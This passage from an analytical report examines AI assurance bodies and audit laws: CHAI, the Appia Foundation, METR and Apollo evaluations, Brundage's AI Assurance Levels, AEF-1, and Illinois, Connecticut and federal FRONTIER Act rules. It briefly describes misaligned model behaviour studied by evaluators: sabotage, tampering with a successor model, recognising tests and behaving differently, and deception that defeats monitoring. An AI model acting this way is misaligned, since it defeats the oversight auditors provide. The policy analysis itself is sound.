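Weak demand and politics are hard to separate as causes of the laboratories' failure. The officials' article appeared months after CHAI had dropped the laboratories, so it cannot have been the reason. But the Republican letters and the 2024 election came before CHAI dropped them, and Anderson has an interest in saying that CHAI simply listened to its members. The demand explanation is still believable, because CHAI had hundreds of member hospitals and does not seem to have obtained a promise from any of them to refuse untested models.

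Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the officials attacked it. Anderson said no hospitals had left and several had joined. Membership had cost the two companies little, and they could withdraw without giving up a certificate that their customers wanted.

### The coalition in 2026

CHAI now mainly runs working groups and writes guidance. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) describes a CHAI programme from July that helps public health agencies try generative AI for tasks such as translation and predicting waves of drug use. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licences for up to 2,000 users. The agencies are supposed to evaluate the technology as well as adopt it, but free products from two developers could discourage them from looking at others. The risk would be greater if CHAI certified the products, but it does not claim that they have passed any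 test.

In the interview *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson discussed state "sandboxes", in which companies can test health AI under state supervision. He said the industry's biggest obstacle was the lack of proof that these tools work. The laboratories were supposed to provide that proof. The American Heart Association is developing a smaller laboratory with Dandelion Health, limited to models for heart and related diseases.

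### The Appia Foundation's thirteen members

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026. Appia plans to turn general AI standards, such as those from ISO, into criteria specific enough to check. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced 13 initial members. Appia groups them by role on its website, and the last column of the table below adds what each group probably wants, judging by its business.

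| Role | Members | Probable interest in the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Provide models, platforms or chips | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Requirements they can meet cheaply |
| Use AI in their products and services | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Strict checks on suppliers, lighter ones on themselves |
| Assess AI or help companies comply | Naaia, Nemko | Criteria that create demand for their services |
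| Insure AI | Armilla AI | Criteria that predict claims |

This group is more balanced than the vendors who helped write AIUC-1, because six of its members buy AI that the others might sell them, but no member represents the public. Appia says it will form an advisory board with people from universities, governments and civil society, but an advisory board can be ignored, as retailers found with PCI DSS.

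### What membership buys and who votes

Appia has three levels of membership. General members help set the direction of all its work, and contributors take part in the projects that interest them. Appia invites companies to join at these two levels on its website. Steering members rank above both, and a Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. Members write the criteria in working groups open to all members. On its website, Appia presents early membership as a chance to influence the criteria while they are still being developed.

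The Linux Foundation calls this arrangement "neutrally governed". Neither its announcement nor Appia's FAQ gives the membership fees, names the Steering Committee or explains who votes on the finished criteria. Product makers also vote on LEED's criteria, but outsiders know who can vote and what majority a new version needs.

Appia's voting rules should be in its governing documents. A guide from its host, the Joint Development Foundation, says that each project has a membership agreement, a charter and, where needed, charters for its working groups. Under the charter of another project at the foundation, the Steering Committee approves new members, and the host mainly confirms that the project follows its corporate purpose and policies. If Appia's charter is similar, buyers could learn little from the Linux Foundation's name about whether OpenAI or Google could block a requirement, since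 the host would leave such decisions to the project.

### How one company's evidence would serve another

Appia's criteria will come in modules, so each company shows only what relates to its own part of an AI system. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a Norwegian testing group, gives the example of a company that sets up an AI tool for recruitment. The developer of the underlying model would first show that the model meets the relevant criteria. The company setting up the tool could then rely on that evidence and would only have to show that it had done its own part properly. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through".

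Suppose 200 companies build products on one model, and a full assessment of the model costs $100,000. Separate assessments would cost $20 million in total, so sharing one would save $19.9 million. But if the shared assessment has a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw, there is a 5% chance that all 200 products contain it. A second, independent assessment would reduce that chance to 0.25% for another $100,000, which seems well worth paying for a widely used model.

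Modules also allow failures that no single company is responsible for. A model and the recruitment software might each pass their own tests but rank candidates unfairly when used together, so someone would still need to test the whole system.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says third parties will check conformity with standards. Appia itself commits only to writing the criteria. Its website says it is keeping open whether it will own any certification scheme, and that meeting its criteria will not prove compliance with the law.

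Nemko's announcement gave a schedule for the rest of 2026: a full white paper and detailed specifications in August, a webinar and newsletter in September, and a conference or round table in October and November. It is unclear how much of this Appia has delivered. OPAQUE, which sells technology that protects data during processing, has joined Appia since the launch.

### Members who may later be assessed

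CHAI and Appia both let companies help write criteria that might later apply to them. CHAI planned to separate the laboratories from the developers and to make the laboratories disclose conflicts of interest. Appia's public statements contain no similar rule for assessors, perhaps because Appia has not decided how assessment will work. Nemko may help write the criteria and then sell assessments against them, as the large accounting firms did with SOC 2.

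Neither body seems to have announced a rule that keeps members out of decisions affecting their own products. Such a rule would be hard to apply at Appia, because a requirement for AI models affects OpenAI, Google and Microsoft at once, and these members know the most about the subject. Publishing each draft with members' comments and votes would be more practical.

In statements for Appia's launch, 12 of the 13 members praised shared criteria, but none promised to submit its own AI for assessment or to require its suppliers to conform. OpenAI's article names eight other standards bodies and industry groups it takes part in, so joining one more is weak evidence of commitment. A promise from the six members that use AI in their products would be stronger evidence. Mastercard has experience imposing criteria on other companies through PCI DSS. If it put Appia's criteria into its contracts with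 AI suppliers, Appia would have its first anchor adopter.

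## Audits of the leading AI developers

METR and Apollo Research test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They publish reports instead of issuing certificates, and they depend for much of their evidence on a few companies, any of which can refuse to cooperate. The first developer to cooperate may therefore matter more to an auditor than Starbucks did to TransFair, because the developer controls what the auditor can find out.

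### A handful of clients who hold the evidence

Brundage and colleagues count an AI system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. If only five companies had such systems and all paid one auditor equal fees, each would provide 20% of the auditor's income. That is above the usual warning level, and the auditor could not recruit a sixth frontier company to reduce it. Work for smaller AI companies would lower the percentage, but it would not replace access to the leading ones.

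Black-box access means sending an AI product questions and reading its answers, which anyone can do with a public product. In January 2026, most evaluators had only this level of access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Auditors may also need evidence from outside the model, such as training data, incident records and notes from the meetings where managers decided to release it.

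Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might itself help someone build one. Auditors can read such material on the public's behalf, but the developer decides how much they read. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes risk assessment as the job of internal teams, with outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

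There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide assess frontier AI safety full-time for non-profits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-resourced evaluator, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. As a government body, it needs no fees from developers, but it still relies on them for access to models before release.

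### What outsiders saw in 2025

METR's report on GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, also assessed the risk from OpenAI's models some months ahead, using what OpenAI had privately told METR it expected from them. METR concluded that Codex-Max and its likely near-term successors were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by operating outside human control. METR could test Codex-Max, but it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the future models.

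METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI had another kind of influence over METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR disclosed in the report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It examined the company's methods, test results, safeguards and information about how the company used the models. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it had reservations about parts of the argument. It also saw unredacted material, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first real audits of a frontier developer, at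 the lowest of their four levels. Its main limitation is that Anthropic had gathered most of the evidence, and a reviewer who relies on a company's evidence can spot faulty reasoning much more easily than missing facts.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to comment on its safety work before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They read early drafts about attempts to increase the model's dangerous abilities through further training, and suggested changes that OpenAI was free to ignore. Advice before release is especially valuable for such a model because a company cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

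By January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, the deepest pilots with METR and Apollo had provided:

- testing through an API, the connection that software uses to send requests to a model
- some access to chains of thought and internal documents
- versions of models that do not refuse harmful requests
- private statements from the company
- one interview with a member of staff.

Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to run their tests, and sometimes had only days. Developers changed models during the tests or substituted weaker versions when their computers were overloaded. Many developers would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training, even though a model trained on them can do well on the test without being any safer.

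Even with limited access, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei urged developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that evaluators work inside the companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year.

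*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The six use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

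Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for this arrangement. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a developer may use a model internally for months before then, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing final versions could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

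Apollo has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain from wider use of embedded evaluators. It also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. If the same developers bought Watcher and admitted Apollo's evaluators, Apollo could be judging safeguards it had supplied. AIUC faces the same problem when it helps vendors fix gaps. The argument about timing is still sound, because nobody can inspect an earlier version of a model without access to it.

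Critics think that working inside a company will make evaluators too friendly with it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, described to Krywko the badge, desk and Friday drinks that come with such an arrangement. The law professor Lilian Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to give evaluators that access without the risk that they become too friendly. Moving them between companies every year or so might help, though they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them effective.

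Some of these ties already existed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment depends on it operationally, at least to some degree.

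Amodei reserved the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but ruled out redacting findings because they were unfavourable. The exception for proprietary material is worrying because it could cover almost anything about how Anthropic trains its models. The risk would be smaller if METR could always say when a redaction had removed something important to its conclusion.

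Employee-like access may also distort the tests. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI lab employee. METR's team could therefore see slightly better behaviour through staff accounts than the public sees, and should repeat some of its tests through ordinary accounts.

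### Four levels of assurance

A January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, proposes what an audit of a frontier developer should involve. Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing only the public product would not qualify as an audit.

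They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled, even though an internal version has fewer safeguards and more permissions. The company might also connect the audited model to a new tool a week after the audit, or thieves could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the same shift from auditing models to auditing organisations.

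The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. The cost figures are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with API access and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and failures of basic safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
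| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
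| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's AAL indicates how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is. An auditor could complete an AAL-3 audit and be highly confident that the safeguards are terrible. If a developer advertised "AAL-2", many buyers would probably mistake it for a safety grade.

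Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They judge that AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, that AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and that AAL-4 is not yet feasible. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, who would get more work if developers accepted deeper audits. But those evaluators gain little prestige from a ranking that places their own best work at the lowest level.

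METR's team at Anthropic may go beyond AAL-1, since it has continuing access and can presumably talk to many more people than in 2025. In addition to on-site access, AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect the audit, and payment from someone other than the developer.

The fees are small for companies that can afford to train frontier models, so cost is unlikely to deter the largest developers. The harder problem is the lack of agreed criteria. Existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so for now an auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own policies. Brundage and colleagues note that those policies often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. A developer could therefore pass a thorough audit by following a lenient policy it wrote itself, without having to persuade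 a committee to adopt criteria that suit it, as founding partners usually must.

### Safeguards for the auditor's independence

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate a new confidential contract for each assessment, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms on access, independence and reporting, so that a company cannot shop around for the least demanding auditor. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

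Auditors would disclose all their financial ties to the companies they audit, and lead auditors would own no shares in them. Audit firms would keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This last rule is awkward in a field with only a few hundred specialists, many of whom have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The paper suggests letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

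Who should pay for audits is less settled. The paper lists insurers, regulators, large customers and an industry levy as alternatives to payment by the audited company, without choosing among them, and calls for progress by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A pooled fund would prevent a single developer from punishing an auditor by withholding a fee, but it would not protect an auditor who annoyed all the developers, for instance by calling for a stricter standard, especially if the developers' own industry body controlled the money.

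#### An overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The AI version would be a non-profit with powers granted by government. It would write auditing standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Government would give final approval to the standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries to attract experts.

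The overseer could give a second auditor the same access and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. This is the most direct way to detect a lenient auditor, but no scheme described so far makes it routine. The paper also proposes that many board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments have the power to appoint and remove members so that no single government controls the body.

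The proposal would fix a weakness of AIUC-1, whose owner approves its own auditors, but it needs new laws, which could take years. The paper acknowledges that financial auditors have struggled with conflicts of interest since the reforms, despite oversight. An overseer of AI auditors could also inspect an audit properly only if developers let another organisation see their secrets.

Public procurement could create demand sooner. The paper recommends that when governments require audits of the AI they buy, they specify the audit level, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation. LEED grew partly because a government imposed a similar rule on its own buildings, but plenty of architects were able to learn LEED. If governments demanded AI audits faster than the field could train auditors, many of the audits would probably be shallow.

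### AEF-1, a standard for the evaluators

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Their first standard, AEF-1, covers how evaluators work and what they disclose. It does not set a safety level that models must reach, so a developer cannot pass it.

Under AEF-1, a report should identify the evaluator, the scope of the work, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on the results. They should be free to choose their own methods, so they do more than repeat the developer's tests.

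These disclosure rules make a developer's influence visible but don't remove it. If a company gives an evaluator one week, withholds the model's chain of thought and insists on approving the text, it could still control much of what the public learns. But if the report disclosed these conditions, readers would know to discount a favourable conclusion. If all evaluators insisted on the same disclosures, they would also find it easier to refuse a company that wanted to hide its conditions.

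Evaluators wrote AEF-1 and will apply it to their own work, much as accountants wrote the SOC 2 criteria and then sold the audits. This gives them some reason to choose rules that their existing contracts already satisfy. In *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage), the founder of one member organisation calls AEF-1 a great start but only an early "bronze standard". A stricter version would have to specify, for example, when developers must show auditors how they train their models. That would be harder to agree on because developers would have to make concessions.

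### AVERI and its supporters

Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a think tank that promotes independent audits of all frontier developers. It launched in January 2026 with the message that AI companies should not grade their own homework (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). AVERI helped write AEF-1 and plans to develop a more detailed "gold standard".

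AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI was aiming for $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year with all costs included. Its donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and AIUC, and Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of the funding.

AVERI accepts API credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered credits. The rule seems a sensible compromise, since credits are useful for testing but cannot pay salaries. It does not apply to developers' employees, and several who are not executives have donated. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these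 donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but some of them may also own shares that could lose value after a harsh audit.

AVERI also has ties to other assurance organisations. AIUC gave it money, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani is a co-author of the auditing paper. Bri Treece, who works for Fathom, is another co-author and advises AVERI. The paper recommends that governments require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance for AI risks when they sell to the public sector. AIUC would probably benefit from a larger market for such cover. None of this shows that a donor influenced a recommendation, and there are good independent arguments for insurance. Still, there is a great deal of overlap between the organisations that propose the rules for AI audits, those that fund the work and those that hope to sell related services.

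AVERI says it does not intend to be an auditor "exactly". It planned pilot audits with developers to show that such audits can be done, and would leave large-scale auditing to others. It does not appear to have published results from any pilot since its launch. Because AVERI does not depend on audit fees, it has less reason than a commercial firm to please the companies it examines. But it cannot run a pilot without a willing developer, so it still has to stay on good terms with at least one.

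### What a developer gains by going first

An early audit can find problems before they become expensive incidents, and it can reassure large customers. If a model later causes harm, the audit may help the developer show in court that it took reasonable care. The first developer to be audited also gets to set expectations for everyone else. If evaluators, journalists and regulators get used to Anthropic's terms, which allow publication but reserve redaction rights, a later request for stronger terms may look excessive.

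Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that frontier developers should engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, so the requirement would have meant little extra work for Anthropic, while a rival without an outside reviewer would have had to find one. This fits the pattern of founding partners proposing what they already do. The requirement would still have been an improvement, because Brundage and colleagues found that developers such as Meta and xAI had been less consistent about outside assessment, and they knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release.

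A developer that goes first is also at a disadvantage if others do not follow, because it may have to delay a release to fix what the auditor finds while a competitor releases an untested model. A joint commitment, like that of the bloc of 20 vendors in the worked example, reduces this disadvantage. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But such a pledge does not specify how deep an audit must go, so a company could keep it with a far shallower assessment than its competitors accept. Until laws such as Illinois's audit mandate take effect, a developer can also withdraw from a joint commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

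A developer's leverage over an evaluator comes mostly from control of future access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model, and would then lose the knowledge that makes others listen to it. Limiting income from a single client doesn't solve this problem, which also affects non-profits that refuse all fees.

A public invitation gives the evaluator some leverage. Anthropic has announced that METR will publish its results, so expelling the team after a harsh report would draw attention to that report. Anthropic could reduce access much more quietly by answering questions slowly or leaving evaluators out of important meetings. METR could make this harder by regularly publishing how many of its requests Anthropic had refused or delayed. If a second developer admitted METR on similar terms, readers could compare the two records, and METR could continue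 working with one developer if the other withdrew.

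## Laws that create demand for AI auditors

A law can replace an anchor adopter by making audits compulsory. In the worked example at the start, nobody would pay $40,000 for a certificate until 20 vendors held it. If a state fined every uncertified vendor $50,000, all 100 would get certified, even if no buyer had heard of the certificate. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

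A law that requires audits does not ensure that the audits are good. Vendors that certify voluntarily need buyers to trust the certificate, but vendors that certify to avoid a fine need only satisfy the state. If the state accepts both a strict audit that costs $40,000 and a lenient one that costs $15,000, most vendors will probably choose the lenient one. If legislators don't also specify what auditors check and who chooses them, companies will make those decisions.

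### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

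The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a dangerous model but little revenue would not need an audit, though it would still have to publish a short report on each new model. The Act also does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

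The Act deals with catastrophes, meaning single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, escape its developer's control, or help someone build a biological weapon. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for such dangers, what safeguards it uses, how it protects its model weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally.

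The auditor checks whether the developer has published this framework, followed it and met the Act's disclosure rules. But the Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the test and added the safeguards, but has no basis in the Act for failing the company because it chose 80% when 50% would have been safer.

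Developers have a reason to promise little, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because outsiders can compare them and a developer must publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its own.

Developers choose their auditors and may pay them, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No generally accepted standards for auditing AI safety exist yet, so the first few auditors will probably set them by example. Illinois does not license these auditors, and the Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer or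 stop an auditor from selling advice to the company it audits.

Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will have few working papers for anyone else to check.

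The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the Act and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority. It must also list the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and state officials also get the redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly gave them no clear right to demand the full text, although the developer must keep it for at least five years.

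A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue. An audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels costs an estimated $1 million or more, so a first fine could be cheaper than a thorough audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known developer more than the fine.

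Illinois could have chosen the auditors itself without spending taxpayers' money. It already charges large developers a yearly share of the cost of administering the Act, and it could have added the auditors' pay to that charge.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

Under another proposal, governments would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it keeps its promises. In an essay that LawAI republished, the law professor Gabriel Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators. Governments license those regulators and hold them responsible for meeting safety standards. Dean Ball proposed a related scheme that he compared to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model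 legislation.

Under Fathom's proposal, the government would authorise a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and human control of AI systems. A developer that passed would gain a "rebuttable presumption" that it had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. If someone sued over harm caused by its AI, the court would assume the developer had met that standard unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

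Such a reward could also lead developers to seek certification before any customer asks for it. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in legal claims, and the presumption would cut that by a fifth. The developer would then pay up to $2 million a year for certification.

The case for private verifiers rests on speed and knowledge. Legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it do, and a test written into law may be useless once models can recognise it. Competing IVOs could replace an outdated test much faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

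### Connecticut, California and Virginia

Connecticut has gone furthest. The General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot running from October 2027 to March 2031. The Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that this provision replaced a similar one in SB 5, the state's broader AI law, where some accounts place the pilot.

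Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable, how to measure that risk and what target to set. The department can reject a weak proposal, but the organisation that wants to sell the verification writes the first draft of the criteria. That organisation could have a commercial reason to propose targets that many developers can meet.

Verification is voluntary. A developer can use it as evidence if a private party sues over an injury or property damage, as long as the harm is within the scope the state approved. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. A jury could still give the evidence little weight, so the benefit is much smaller than the presumption Fathom proposed.

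The commissioner can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the failure reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. Officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then they may know how many developers took part, but probably not whether verified models cause less harm.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered a larger reward by shielding developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study the IVO model, so it has not decided whether verification would be compulsory or what developers would gain from it.

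### The federal FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make checks compulsory. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it in July 2026. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, another supporter, Scott Peters, argued for uniform national standards instead of different rules in each state.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate checks. Every large frontier developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an IVO to assess whether their frameworks and practices were adequate. A developer counts as "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. For "large", the figures are $50 million and $1 billion,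 so a heavily funded start-up with modest sales could escape the Illinois audit and still need a federal one.

Under the IVO's standard, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even if its users get the benefits and everyone else bears the losses. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they disagreed about the probability of damage.

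The bill is stricter about the IVOs themselves. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and report where their money came from. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out. This would give IVOs a good reason to record the problems they find. It might also lead them to recommend every fix they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

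Breaches of the transparency and audit rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A developer that went a year without its compliance audit could therefore owe $365 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than the fine in Illinois.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July bill, points out that the bill would license IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress has not passed the bill. If a federal law required equally strict audits and incident reports, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

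| Law or bill | Compulsory or rewarded | Legal benefit to the developer | Who selects the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory from 2028 | None beyond avoiding a penalty | Developer, from any competent firm |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary, with a reward | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs |
| California SB 813 (failed) | Voluntary, with a reward | Shield from liability | Developer, from accredited organisations |
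| Virginia study | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Compulsory | None needed to attract developers | Developer, with licensed IVOs for the largest |

### Should developers choose their own referees?

Weil's objection is based on the last column of the table. An IVO that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose among IVOs will look for a lenient one. Competition would then lower standards. Weil thinks a liability shield makes this worse, because the developer no longer gains from reducing risk in ways the certificate doesn't cover.

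Supporters of IVOs rely on the licence to prevent this. Fathom argues that the July bill holds all verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Weil replies that if the government could second-guess verifiers' technical judgements, it would hardly need verifiers.

Weil's reply goes a little too far, since checking some of a verifier's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. Reviewers in the SOC 2 scheme can learn a lot by comparing about five reports. But there may be only a handful of very large AI developers, so a government that rechecked a useful sample would itself be assessing much of the industry. Revocation is also a slow remedy if the regulator has to wait for something to go wrong.

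Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine developers from the outset. Accredited private verifiers might later supplement these examinations, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers could no longer choose a lenient examiner, although they could still lobby the government that employs the examiners.

### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

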